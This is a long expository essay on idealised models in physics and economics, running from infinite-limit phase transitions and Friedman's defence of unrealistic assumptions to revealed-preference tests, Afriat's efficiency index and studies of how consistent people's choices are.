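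On this account the ideal gas law has value of its own alongside van der Waals's equation, because it shows what carbon dioxide, helium and nitrogen have in common, while his equation needs a new a and b for each of them. Potochnik calls the simple law "a standalone epistemic achievement" that a more accurate equation does not replace. But an idealisation that suits one purpose may not suit another. The ideal gas law is useless for finding out how strongly carbon dioxide molecules attract one another, because it assumes that they don't. Potochnik's view also still requires checking that the gas in fact follows the pattern.

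### Infinitely many molecules

If we squeeze the mole of carbon dioxide into a tenth of a litre at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 246 atmospheres. The real pressure stays below 70, because some of the gas turns into liquid. Van der Waals's equation at least predicts that the gas will condense. But the standard theory of such changes, known as phase transitions, depends on the stranger false assumption that the substance contains infinitely many molecules.

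*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual definition of a phase transition as a discontinuity, at one exact temperature, in a quantity such as the free energy (roughly, the energy available to do work). With a finite number of molecules, these quantities all change smoothly. A discontinuity can appear only when the theorist calculates the free energy per molecule and lets the number of molecules, N, grow without limit. Taken literally, the definition implies that water in a kettle cannot boil, because the kettle holds a finite number of molecules, such as 10²⁵.

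A crude example shows how smooth curves can approach a jump. Suppose N molecules must be either all liquid or all gas, and the probability of gas is 1/(1 + e^(−Nx)), where x is zero at the boiling point and rises with temperature. Just above the boiling point, at x = 0.001, the probability of gas is 0.52 for a hundred molecules and 0.99995 for ten thousand. For 10²⁵ molecules, the change happens within a temperature range too narrow for any thermometer to detect. The curve is still smooth, and the probability jumps from zero to one only if N is infinite.

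The philosopher John Earman proposed that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealisation is removed. *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems* (2026) discusses this principle and his suggestion that idealisations may still be essential to progress in physics. Robert Batterman went further in 2002, arguing that some infinite idealisations are essential to explanation.

Much of the support for Batterman's view comes from universality, the fact that very different materials can behave identically on a large scale. Above 304 kelvin, carbon dioxide's liquid and gas are no longer distinct. As carbon dioxide warms towards that temperature, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to the remaining temperature gap raised to a power of about 0.33. The same power describes other fluids and the fading magnetism of certain magnets. Van der Waals's equation,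 despite its added realism, gives a power of 0.5. A far cruder model, which represents a fluid as a grid of cells that are each full or empty, gives the right one. Physicists explain the agreement by renormalisation, which blurs a system's fine detail step by step to see which features survive. They usually apply it to an infinite system.

Collin Rice generalises the point in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, which rejects the idea that a good model consists of an accurate part that explains and an inaccurate part that is harmless. Often the distortions run all through the model and allow the modeller to use a mathematical technique, so removing them would leave no model. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Rice argues instead from universality, that a model may stand in for its target because both belong to a class of systems that share their large-scale behaviour.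 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics doubt that this can explain anything unless the model and target also have some features in common. The fluid and the magnet do share some features, since both are three-dimensional and have short-range forces.

Norton denies that phase transitions require an infinite system. If they did, he argued in a talk reported by the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, every boiling kettle would refute the atomic theory of matter. In his terms, the infinite limit provides an approximation to the ordinary kettle, and we don't even need to imagine an infinite one.

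Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, concedes more to Batterman. He accepts that taking the limit lets physicists deduce new behaviour that they could not deduce for any finite N. But he argues that a weaker, "still vivid" version of that behaviour appears before the limit, and that only this version is physically real. In the crude example, it is the steep curve rather than the vertical jump. *Not Quite Killing It* (2025) lists several other philosophers who have reached similar conclusions about phase transitions.

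Strevens takes a position in between, using an example from biology. Suppose half of a population has a useful trait, and 60 per cent of the next generation can be expected to have it. Chance will push the real figure above or below 60. If each individual's trait is an independent draw, the typical deviation is about 15 percentage points in a population of ten and 1.5 points in a population of a thousand. Biologists therefore say that chance plays no part in an infinite population. But an infinite population has no definite percentage with the trait, because with endless supplies of both types, one could line them up alternately and get a half, or take two of one for each of the other and get two thirds. Strevens concludes that biologists are really extending the trend in the finite models to its limit, rather than setting the population size to infinity. On his view, the result is a real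 explanatory model, whereas Norton would consider it just an aid to calculation.

Norton and Butterfield seem right about whether such a model can be trusted, because the finite models show how quickly the error shrinks. Their arguments do less to undermine Batterman's point about explanation, since nobody would discover why a fluid and a magnet share an exponent by following 10²⁵ particles one at a time.

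### What a model of a chooser would need

Strevens's justification can work for models of people. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, describes four competing petrol stations on one corner that charge the same price to a tenth of a cent. The standard explanation is that customers know all four prices, consistently prefer to keep their money, and regard the petrol as identical, so a station that charged more would have no customers. None of these assumptions is quite true, but if drivers can find out the prices with very little effort, assuming that it takes no effort makes no difference to this explanation, though it would make a great difference to an explanation of why petrol stations put up such large signs.

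An economist can check this by looking at the prices. If she instead wanted to know what one particular driver prefers, she would have to show that his hurry, habits and failure to notice the signs make no difference to what his choice reveals. Measuring the pressure settles such questions for the gas, but the driver's choice, like the walker's with her umbrella, fits more than one set of wants.

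The argument from universality would require her to show that very different individuals produce the same overall behaviour. Weatherson gives an example from auctions of the right to drill for oil in the Gulf of Mexico. Firms that already drilled in adjacent areas, and so had a good idea of how much oil there was, made large profits on average. The others made roughly none. Economists explain this with a game in which two bidders compete for a prize worth between 0 and 1. One bidder knows its value, x, and the other knows only that all values in the range are equally likely. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the informed bidder offers x/2 and the uninformed one picks a bid at random between 0 and 1/2. When the uninformed bidder wins with a bid of 0.3, the prize must be worth less than 0.6, and so 0.3 on average, which leaves no profit. The informed bidder's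 expected profit is x²/2.

Real firms might arrive at such bids by calculation, from fear that their plans will leak, or because firms that bid differently go bankrupt. Weatherson thinks this variety is a problem for Strevens, whose theory requires the possible causes in an explanation to form a continuous range. The variety is an advantage for predicting the average profit, since the prediction does not depend on how any firm makes its decisions. For the same reason, we can learn very little from the average profit about what goes on inside a firm, just as a physicist who knew only that an exponent was 0.33 could not tell whether it came from a fluid or a magnet.

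## The profit-maximising firm: judging assumptions by their predictions

Economists have long explained markets without looking closely at the people in them. John Stuart Mill defended the practice in an 1836 essay on the definition of political economy, the old name for economics. As Mäki recounts in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions* (2020), Mill's political economist treats a person "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge how best to get it. Mill allowed this person only two other motives, a dislike of work and a desire to enjoy expensive pleasures now, because both constantly conflict with the desire for wealth. He did not think anybody was really like this, but he thought the desire for wealth was strong enough in buying, selling and working for wages that an economist could work out its effects first, as though the other motives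 did not exist.

The second step was to correct the answer. Mill called the omitted influences "disturbing causes" and compared them with friction in mechanics. Suppose weavers earn more in the next town. The economist deduces that weavers will move there until wages are equal, then allows for those who stay because of family or habit. At first this allowance may be a guess, but Mill expected that many disturbing causes would turn out to have laws of their own, as friction does.

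The comparison holds only if motives combine as forces do and the disturbing causes can be measured separately, as a physicist can measure friction by tilting the plane. The obvious way to measure a weaver's attachment to his street is to see how large a wage he turns down, but that is what the economist was trying to predict. Mill was cautious about the method's scope and did not apply its conclusions to conduct in which wealth is not the main object.

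### Friedman's argument

By the 1930s economists had a more exact version of Mill's wealth-seeker, a firm that maximises profit by expanding output until the cost of making one more unit (its marginal cost) equals the revenue from selling it (its marginal revenue). Researchers then asked businessmen how they set their prices, and many replied that they added a margin to their average cost. Critics concluded that the theory was false. Milton Friedman answered them in a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, which became the most cited and most disputed work on method in twentieth-century economics.

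Friedman begins with a falling ball. The formula s = ½gt², which gives the distance s fallen in time t, is exact in a vacuum, but air at sea level exerts a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. That is close enough to zero for the formula to work for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather. The formula also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there, because the ball falls far enough to reach its top speed. Deciding whether the pressure can be ignored therefore requires comparing the formula with actual falls, not just measuring the pressure. Friedman counts a statement of where the formula works as part of the hypothesis.

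Friedman's next example is the leaves on a tree, which are arranged roughly as if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move wherever it liked. This hypothesis correctly implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side, and that the difference shrinks or disappears on a northern slope. Leaves actually know nothing and don't move around, but they grow better in the sun. Friedman prefers this explanation, but only because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests.

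Friedman's next example is an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by supposing that he measures the angles and solves the equations of motion, even if he says that he "just figures it out". He wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't reach much the same result. Friedman argues that firms likewise behave, over a wide range of circumstances, as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and were maximising their expected returns. He thinks asking businessmen whether they do this calculation is about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

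Friedman explains the leaves' behaviour by growth and the player's by practice, so he also needs to explain why firms would act as if they were maximising profit. His explanation is competition. A firm may set its prices by habit or even by chance, but if it happens to act as a well-informed maximiser would, it prospers and expands. Otherwise, it loses money and survives only as long as somebody outside supplies more.

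Friedman holds that an important theory explains much by little, so its assumptions must leave out or misdescribe most of what is going on. In general, he writes, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", though he adds in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant theory. He thinks assumptions should be judged by whether they are good enough approximations for the purpose at hand, and that only the accuracy of the theory's predictions can show this. The predictions that count are those about the phenomena the theory was designed to explain.

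One of his own examples shows how narrow that range can be. He expected economists who treated cigarette companies as perfect competitors selling identical goods to predict correctly how a higher cigarette tax would affect shop prices. The same assumption would have misled them about the effect of price controls in the Second World War. Perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes as costs rose and prices stayed fixed, but the real companies made many more, presumably to protect their brands and market shares.

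The argument from competition is weaker than it looks, because bankruptcy removes only firms that make losses, and a firm can earn far less than the maximum profit without making a loss. Maximisers can dominate only by outgrowing the others, which may take a long time. Suppose two firms start with equal capital and reinvest all their earnings, but one earns 5 per cent a year on its capital and the other 3. The better firm will need about 114 years to own nine tenths of their combined capital. Friedman also appeals to the theory's long record of uncontradicted predictions. This evidence matters most by his own standard, but he concedes that it is scattered through memoranda and articles and very hard to document.

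### Using a successful assumption somewhere else

Friedman discusses a case in which an economist's purpose changes from predicting what firms do to finding out what they intended. Some industries used to quote delivered prices as though every shipment came from the same place, whichever factory it came from. An economist can predict where this practice will appear by assuming that businessmen pursue profit by any means, including monopoly. A prosecutor wants to know whether particular businessmen conspired to fix prices. She cannot assume the conspiracy and needs letters or memoranda to prove it. Friedman says that success in predicting the practice does not imply success in finding out what businessmen intended.

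He adds, however, that an assumption's success at one task should make us somewhat more confident in using it for another. For instance, he thinks economists have some reason to expect less racial discrimination by employers in competitive industries, because the assumption that employers care only about money has worked well elsewhere. Weatherson thinks this inference is a mistake. If a model succeeds despite its false picture of people, its success suggests that the falsehood makes no difference to that particular result, not that the picture is nearly true. The success therefore offers no support for using the same picture to explain discrimination. He accepts that the inference is better when the two subjects are closely related. One of his readers suggested also requiring that we know why the idealisation worked the first time and can see that the reason still applies.

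### Several claims behind one assumption

The philosopher Alan Musgrave replied to Friedman in 1981 that economists use the word "assumption" for at least three different claims. An economist who assumes that a country has no foreign trade may mean that the country's trade makes too little difference to matter, which Musgrave calls a negligibility assumption. She may mean that her theory applies only to countries with no trade, a domain assumption. Or she may be ignoring trade for now and planning to add it later, a heuristic assumption.

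Friedman's praise of unrealistic assumptions fits only the first of these. If the economist is restricting her theory to countries without trade, the less realistic her assumption is, the fewer countries the theory covers. If she is taking a first step, she does not yet expect accurate predictions, so a failed prediction is little evidence against the finished theory. The value of the interviews with businessmen also depends on the kind of assumption. They may not matter if firms' motives make a negligible difference to prices. But if the theory covers only firms that try to maximise profit, asking firms what they try to do is one way to find out where it applies.

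Mäki keeps the three claims under slightly different names and adds a fourth, that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable. He stresses that economists who assume "exports are zero" are asserting a claim behind it, such as "exports are too small to matter here", and not that the country exports nothing. The claim behind the assumption can be true, which makes the use of a false assumption much less paradoxical. Mäki's distinction also shows why an assumption that only simplifies the mathematics needs further defence, since being able to solve an equation is no reason to believe its solution.

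Mäki also objects to Friedman's analogy with a falling ball. Friedman argues in effect that if physicists may assume a vacuum, economists may assume that firms maximise profit. But assuming a vacuum removes an influence that physicists want to ignore. The economic counterpart is assuming that a businessman's other motives, such as loyalty or a wish for a quiet life, have no strength. The desire for profit corresponds to gravity, the cause that remains. A physicist who ignores the air still believes that gravity is pulling on the ball, so on this reading it matters whether firms want profits. Mäki supports this reading with Friedman's remark that a theory asserts which forces are important.

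The same confusion weakens Friedman's joke that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of every trader's eyes. Leaving out eye colour is abstraction and adds no false claim to the theory, whereas critics of the profit-maximising firm were objecting to a claim the theory did contain.

A model can also be useful as a benchmark for explaining why reality differs from it. In 1826 Johann Heinrich von Thünen imagined a single town on a flat, uniformly fertile plain. Farmers in his model balance the price of land against the cost of transport, and their crops end up in rings around the town. A geographer can use the rings to explain how distance affects farming, or she can explain why the real map differs from them, perhaps because of a river or a second town. The sociologist Max Weber proposed a similar use for the perfectly rational actor. The investigator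 works out what such an actor would have done and attributes the difference from what the person actually did to error or emotion. This works only if the investigator already knows what the person wanted. If a baker charges less than the most profitable price, he may have miscalculated, or he may want his neighbours to have cheap bread.

Some theorists claim a value for their models that neither realism nor prediction supports. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, discusses an account by the economist Itzhak Gilboa and three colleagues of how theorists deal with behaviour that seems to contradict the standard assumptions. The theorist adds further assumptions, however far-fetched, until together they imply the behaviour. For example, a theorist can explain people's envy of their neighbours' wealth as rational concern for their children, who will one day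 compete for spouses, with the wealthy at an advantage. The theorist may present the model to a friendly audience as an explanation but, when someone who knows the evidence objects, call it merely a test of what the standard theory can accommodate. Sugden calls this bad faith. He accepts mathematics that theorists openly offer as an exploration of concepts, but he sees little or no scientific value in an explanation that its own author considers implausible. Friedman's standard would not justify such an explanation either, because the theorist chose the extra assumptions to fit a fact he already knew.

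Sugden contrasts this with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is just as unrealistic. Schelling put dimes and pennies on a chequerboard to represent two groups of people, and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. This rule represented only a mild aversion to being in a small minority, yet the coins ended up in sharply separate districts. Commentators disagree about whether Schelling had explained real segregation or only shown one way it might arise. Either way, it would have been wrong to infer from the finished board that the coins represented people who wanted to live among their own kind.

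### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with very simple computer programs to test how much a market's success depends on its traders. The market was a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a deal takes place when a bid and an offer meet. The researchers gave each buyer a value for the goods and each seller a cost. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to make a profit. They picked their bids and offers at random, except that no buyer could bid above its value and no seller could offer below its cost.

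Gode and Sunder measured success by allocative efficiency, the traders' actual gains from exchange as a share of the largest possible gains. With the restriction in place, the random programs came close to 100 per cent. Vernon Smith had shown in 1962 that human traders in double auctions also reach prices and quantities close to those in the textbook theory of competition. Gode and Sunder concluded that this came largely from the structure of the auction, though economists might reasonably have credited it to the traders' shrewdness. They also ran the market with programs that could bid anything, and from the comparison they identified the restriction as the main cause of the high efficiency.

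A simpler sale shows why the restriction has such an effect. Someone sells a ticket to the higher of two bidders, one who values it at $10 and another who values it at $2. If each buyer picks a random bid between zero and their own value, the second will outbid the first only one time in ten. On average, the ticket is then worth $9.20 to the winner, which is 92 per cent of the $10 maximum. If both pick random bids between zero and $10, each wins half the time, and efficiency falls to 60 per cent. The buyers are equally thoughtless in both cases, but efficiency is higher in the first because the cap stops the $2 buyer from bidding more than $2.

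Critics have questioned whether that cap belongs to the market. A real budget limits how much money a buyer has, and a rich man can easily pay $10 for a ticket he values at $2. If he refuses, it is because he doesn't want to waste his money, and the experimenters built that bit of rational behaviour into the programs. The critics add that the programs' prices do not settle down by any reasonable measure. These objections seem fair, so while the result shows that traders need very little sense to exchange goods efficiently, it does not show that they need none.

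The experimenters could calculate efficiency only because they had assigned every value and cost themselves. In an ordinary market, nobody knows what the goods are worth to every buyer. An economist who saw only the sales might well mistake the programs for skilled bargainers.

### Shoppers who choose at random

Gary Becker had made a related argument about shoppers in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Economists usually explain why people buy less of something when its price rises by assuming that they have consistent preferences and choose the best combination of goods they can afford. Becker showed that limited budgets can produce the same result even without such preferences.

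Peck (2006) sets out a version with two goods, in which a household picks a random point on its budget line, the set of purchases that exactly use up its income. If the household has income I and spends a random share α of it on onions at price p, it buys αI/p. The average purchase is therefore

average quantity = ᾱI/p

where ᾱ is the average share. As long as the price does not affect that share, a higher price means fewer onions.

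Suppose each household has $60 to spend and is equally likely to spend any share of it on onions. At $2 a kilogram, a household can buy at most 30 kilograms, and on average it buys 15. At $3, the maximum falls to 20 and the average to 10. A single household still has a one in three chance of buying more onions after the price rise than before. But the average over ten thousand independent households will almost certainly be within a third of a kilogram of the predicted figure.

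Habit can have a similar effect. Take a household that always buys 15 kilograms of onions and spends its other $30 on bread. At the new price its usual shopping costs $75, so it has to buy less of something. Becker treated firms similarly. A firm cannot run at a loss for ever, so it has to choose an output at which it can break even. A higher price widens the range of such outputs, so firms that choose at random within that range will produce more on average. Becker's argument needs only the weaker half of Friedman's, which is that competition eliminates firms that lose money.

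The reasoning has gaps. If shoppers took a high price as a sign of quality, and raised the average share they spent on onions from half to more than three quarters, they would buy more at $3 than at $2. The economist Israel Kirzner also objected that Becker's buyers respond to prices they take as given, so his account still relies on somebody rational to set them (described in Langlois, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, 2009).

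Becker concluded that households behave 'not only "as if" they were rational but also "as if" they were irrational', because the main evidence for the first statement supports the second equally well (quoted by Murray in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, 2024). He meant this as a defence of ordinary economics, since its predictions about markets would survive even if its psychology was wrong. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi admires the argument but finds this use of it very strange. He argues that if the assumption that people maximise utility is superfluous, economists have a reason to stop relying on it.

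### What the demand for onions reveals

Economists use demand both to predict sales and to judge how much a price rise hurts people. Keeping a superfluous assumption is harmless for the first purpose, but it may not be for the second, which requires them to infer what people want from what they buy.

A second imaginary town has ten thousand households, all perfectly consistent. Each has the utility function √(xy), where x is kilograms of onions and y is dollars' worth of everything else. Each household does best by always spending half its income on onions, so with $60 it buys 15 kilograms at $2 a kilogram and 10 at $3. The town's average demand is the same as the random town's at every price. An economist who has only the totals cannot tell the towns apart, and a correct forecast of onion sales supports both descriptions equally.

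She can calculate exactly how much the price rise harms households in the consistent town. Each would need another $13.48 to be as well off as before. She would get the same figure from the random town's sales, but there it wouldn't measure any household's loss. Those households may include a cook who loves onions and a man who throws most of them away, and she couldn't tell which is which from their random purchases. Shalizi concludes that Becker had unintentionally broken the link between market data and people's welfare.

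The economist could learn more by following individual households. In the consistent town, every household cuts its purchase from 15 kilograms to 10. In the random town, about a third buy more onions after the price rises, and a household that faces the same prices twice usually buys a different combination of goods the second time.

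## The consistent shopper: measuring how far choices depart from rationality

An economist who follows one household for long enough can test whether any consistent set of preferences could have produced its purchases. The test grew out of a 1938 proposal by the economist Paul Samuelson to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and define preferences by what people choose, with no reference to their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far, and Samuelson may have changed his mind. But economists kept the idea that purchases are evidence of preferences, and worked out exactly what that evidence can rule out.

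### Two baskets of fruit

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say the first is revealed preferred to the second. The preference is strict if the second basket would have cost less, because she could have bought it and had money left for more goods.

Suppose apples cost $2 a kilogram and pears $1, and the shopper buys four kilograms of apples and one of pears. A week later the prices have swapped, and she buys one kilogram of apples and four of pears.

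| | Cost of 4 kg apples, 1 kg pears | Cost of 1 kg apples, 4 kg pears |
|---|---|---|
| First week (apples $2, pears $1) | $9 (bought) | $6 |
| Second week (apples $1, pears $2) | $6 | $9 (bought) |

Each week she paid $9 for the basket she chose when the other would have cost $6. Each basket is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, and no utility function can assign each a higher number than the other.

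Contradictions can also involve a longer chain of purchases. Basket A may be revealed preferred to B, and B to C, even though the shopper bought C when A would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids such cycles of any length. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits some utility function exactly when it contains no such cycle. The theorem applies to shoppers who would always like a little more of something. Without that condition, any set of purchases would fit some utility function, because a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets might buy anything.

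One half of the theorem is easy to see. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a cycle would require the utility of some basket to be greater than itself. The harder half is to show that a utility function exists whenever there is no cycle, and Afriat's proof does so by constructing one. Suppose the shopper had bought the two baskets the other way round, paying $6 each week when the other basket cost $9. She could not have afforded the other basket in either week, so there is no contradiction. Let x be her kilograms of apples and y her kilograms of pears. One utility function that fits is

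U(x, y) = the smaller of 2x + y and x + 2y

Both baskets score 6. No other basket she could have bought for $6 scores higher, because 2x + y is what a basket cost in the first week and x + 2y is what it cost in the second.

Many other functions fit those two purchases equally well, so even a perfectly consistent record leaves her preferences partly unknown. The theorem does show that two common idealisations are harmless here, namely that utility is continuous and that each further kilogram adds no more of it than the last. If a finite record of purchases at fixed prices fits a utility function of this kind, it also fits one that meets both assumptions, so no such record could prove them false.

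### A number for the contradiction

A single contradiction in a year of shopping fails the test, so economists also want to know how bad a failure is. Afriat suggested counting a basket as rejected only if it would have cost no more than some fraction e of what the shopper spent. Setting e to 1 gives the ordinary test. If e is 0.9, only $8.10 of the fruit buyer's $9 counts, but the other basket cost $6, so the contradiction remains. It disappears when e falls to 2/3, because the amount that counts is then exactly $6. Neither preference is strict any longer, and she could be indifferent between the baskets.

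Afriat's efficiency index is the largest value of e that leaves no contradiction. The fruit buyer's index is 2/3, so her choices are consistent if we count only two thirds of each week's budget. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1.

In *Rationalizability, cost-rationalizability, and Afriat's efficiency index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) interpret the shortfall as overspending. The fruit buyer paid $18 over the two weeks. She could have had the same fruit for $12 by buying the pear basket in the first week and the apple basket in the second. A dealer could earn the $6 difference by buying each basket in the week it was cheaper and selling it to her in the week it was more expensive, much like the dealer who kept swapping stamps with the collector.

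The index resembles a coefficient of friction, since both measure how far a real case is from an ideal one. But a physicist who knows the coefficient can work out the strength of gravity, whereas we cannot tell from a score of 2/3 whether the fruit buyer made her mistake in the first week or the second, or which basket she really prefers. The coefficient is also the same on every slope, but we need experiments to find out whether a person's score stays the same from one setting to another.

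### Twelve hundred Dutch adults

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the index in 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant completed 25 rounds online. In each round the computer drew a sloping line on a graph, and the participant picked a place on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. On one line she could choose 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red, so each extra blue point meant giving up about two thirds of a red one. At the end the researchers picked one round at random and paid her for the points in one of its two accounts, each equally likely to be chosen, at four points to the euro.

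The task resembles shopping for two goods whose prices change from round to round. It is also a gamble, so a cautious person will put something in both accounts. The index measures only how consistent a person's choices are with one another, so the researchers did not have to decide how cautious people ought to be.

The average score was 0.881. Choi and colleagues found no contradictions in the choices of 22.8 per cent of participants, and 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested for treating people as utility maximisers. People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower on average than those with high incomes, and old participants scored 5.1 points lower than young ones.

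The researchers then compared the scores with household wealth. In their main analysis of 517 households, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had about 18 per cent more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family. Other versions of the analysis gave figures between 15 and 19 per cent. The link barely changed when the researchers added past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures a general ability to make decisions, which helps people to build up wealth. That is plausible, though people who own more may have had more practice at dividing money between accounts.

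### Tests that random shoppers pass

A high score means little if almost anybody would get one. Suppose a shopper with $9 a week faces the two sets of fruit prices above and picks a random point on her budget line each time. She contradicts herself only if she buys at least three kilograms of apples when apples are expensive and at least three kilograms of pears when pears are expensive. Each has a one-in-three chance, so she passes the test eight times out of nine despite having no preferences. If one week's budget could buy everything the other could, the budget lines would not cross and she could not fail.

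Economists call a test's ability to catch such shoppers its power. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring it with imaginary people who choose at random, an idea he took from Becker's argument about irrational households. When Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers in their experiment, all of them produced a contradiction, and their average score was 0.659. Only about 5 per cent scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants, so the Dutch scores were not due to an easy test.

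Real shops sell far more than two goods, and random choices are more likely to pass a consistency test when there are more goods, even though there is more to compare. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, with the number of purchases held fixed, the share of possible choices that pass approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as goods are added. In their example with two budgets, about 82 per cent pass with two goods and 95 per cent with three. A contradiction requires at least one basket to be weighted heavily towards goods that were relatively expensive when the shopper bought them. Random spending on hundreds of goods is usually too evenly spread for this, just as a thousand coin tosses rarely give 700 heads.

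More purchases have the opposite effect, because each new one can add a contradiction but cannot remove an old one. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, tested 1,664 Danish households using the barcodes of everything they recorded buying in 2015. Earlier studies used monthly totals, with about two dozen observations per household, and found average scores of 0.97 and 0.99. The Danish households shopped on 129 days on average, and their mean score was 0.51. Crawford and Pless conclude that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budget.

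This conclusion seems too strong, because a household's worst contradiction determines its score. Suppose a household pays $4 for chocolate on Monday, when soap costs $2, and $4 for soap on Thursday, when chocolate costs $2. Its score for the year then can't be higher than 0.5, however carefully it shops the rest of the time. The researchers also lacked about 98 per cent of the prices they needed, because they had no record of what an item cost on days when the household didn't buy it. They filled these gaps by drawing at random from the prices recorded for the same item at other times.

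The household may not have wasted anything, either, if it had run out of soap on Thursday. Crawford and Pless acknowledge that any contradiction can be read as a mistake by someone with fixed preferences or as a perfect choice by someone whose preferences have changed, and that purchases alone cannot distinguish the two. They prefer to speak of waste because it can be calculated from prices, while preferences cannot be observed. That is a good reason to choose the measure, but it is not evidence that the money was wasted. They do have evidence that the scores are more than noise, since people who reported stress or worry about money scored higher than others in similar circumstances. Worried people may compare prices more carefully, or they may just keep to a stricter routine, which would raise their scores whether or not it suited them.

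### The same people in two settings

If the index measured a general ability, people who scored well in an experiment should also score well in a shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this on 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The customers did a 22-round version of the Dutch task, and the researchers also calculated a score from each person's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. The average scores were almost identical (0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket), but customers' two scores were not correlated. Three other indices of consistency gave the same result.

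A weak test could have hidden a real correlation, so the researchers simulated random choosers for both settings. Only 1.5 per cent of these simulated choosers scored above 0.9 in the experiment, and 6.2 per cent in the supermarket. A stricter check compared each person's score with the scores they would have had if their spending patterns had been shuffled among their budgets. By this standard, 77 per cent of people approximately maximised some utility function in the experiment, but only 23 per cent did so in the supermarket. Those who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the rest to pass in the supermarket.

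Scores on similar tasks did correlate somewhat. Another 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Scores for supermarket purchases in different years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. Repeating a measurement may not give the same score. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found low reliability in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total.

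These results don't overturn the Dutch finding about wealth, because an unreliable score would normally weaken such a link rather than create one. But they make it hard to call what the score measures a general ability. In a later version of their study, Chen and colleagues report that the two scores predict different kinds of consumer behaviour, and they suggest that consistency is a set of separate skills. A coefficient of friction also depends on a pair of surfaces rather than on the block alone, but repeated measurements of the same pair agree more closely than repeated measurements of consistency do.

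### Consistent choices of unwanted things

A person can get a perfect score and still make obvious mistakes. Twenty-nine of the Dutch participants put all their points, or nearly all, into the same account almost every time. Anyone who always does this is perfectly consistent. But on a line that offers 50 blue points or 100 red ones, choosing blue means taking an even chance of 50 points instead of an even chance of 100. To look for such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added to each person's choices a mirror image with the colours swapped. The swap should make no difference when both accounts are equally likely to pay out. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

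They also point out that people may follow a simple rule because the problem is hard, and that the rule can produce a consistent ranking that is not their own. A participant who always splits her budget equally between the accounts to avoid doing sums will score 1, as will one who has thought hard about risk and concluded that an equal split suits her best.

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman makes the more general objection that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows the beliefs behind it, as with the walker and her umbrella. Consider a vegetarian who spends half her cheese money on Parmesan and half on cheddar, whatever they cost. Her purchases fit the utility function √(xy) exactly, as those of the consistent onion buyers did, and her score is 1. But she doesn't know that the makers of Parmesan use rennet from calves' stomachs,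 and she would never buy it again if she did. An economist who inferred what she wants from her purchases alone would conclude that a Parmesan voucher was a good present for her.

The economist could say instead that she prefers "cheese she believes to be vegetarian", which is true. But the till records only that she bought Parmesan, so he would have to learn what she believes some other way. Programmers have the same problem when they use inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for estimating a person's goals from their behaviour.

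Amartya Sen had already argued that people can fully understand their options and still choose something other than what they would most enjoy. "Rational Fools" (1977) tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is indignant when the second takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. On a strict revealed-preference view, the second boy is right. But the first boy wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one out of good manners. Sen calls this kind of motive "commitment" and argues that it breaks the link between what people choose and what is good for them.

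Hausman, by contrast, uses "preference" for a person's ranking of options by everything she cares about, including manners, so he would say the first boy does prefer taking the small apple. The two agree that the choice doesn't show which apple would please the boy more. This matters to welfare economists, who use people's choices to measure how well off they are. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, explains that economists do this to avoid imposing their own idea of a good life, either because they think a person's own attitudes determine her wellbeing or because they want to respect her decisions even when she judges badly. She adds that when people act altruistically, their choices don't track their own interest.

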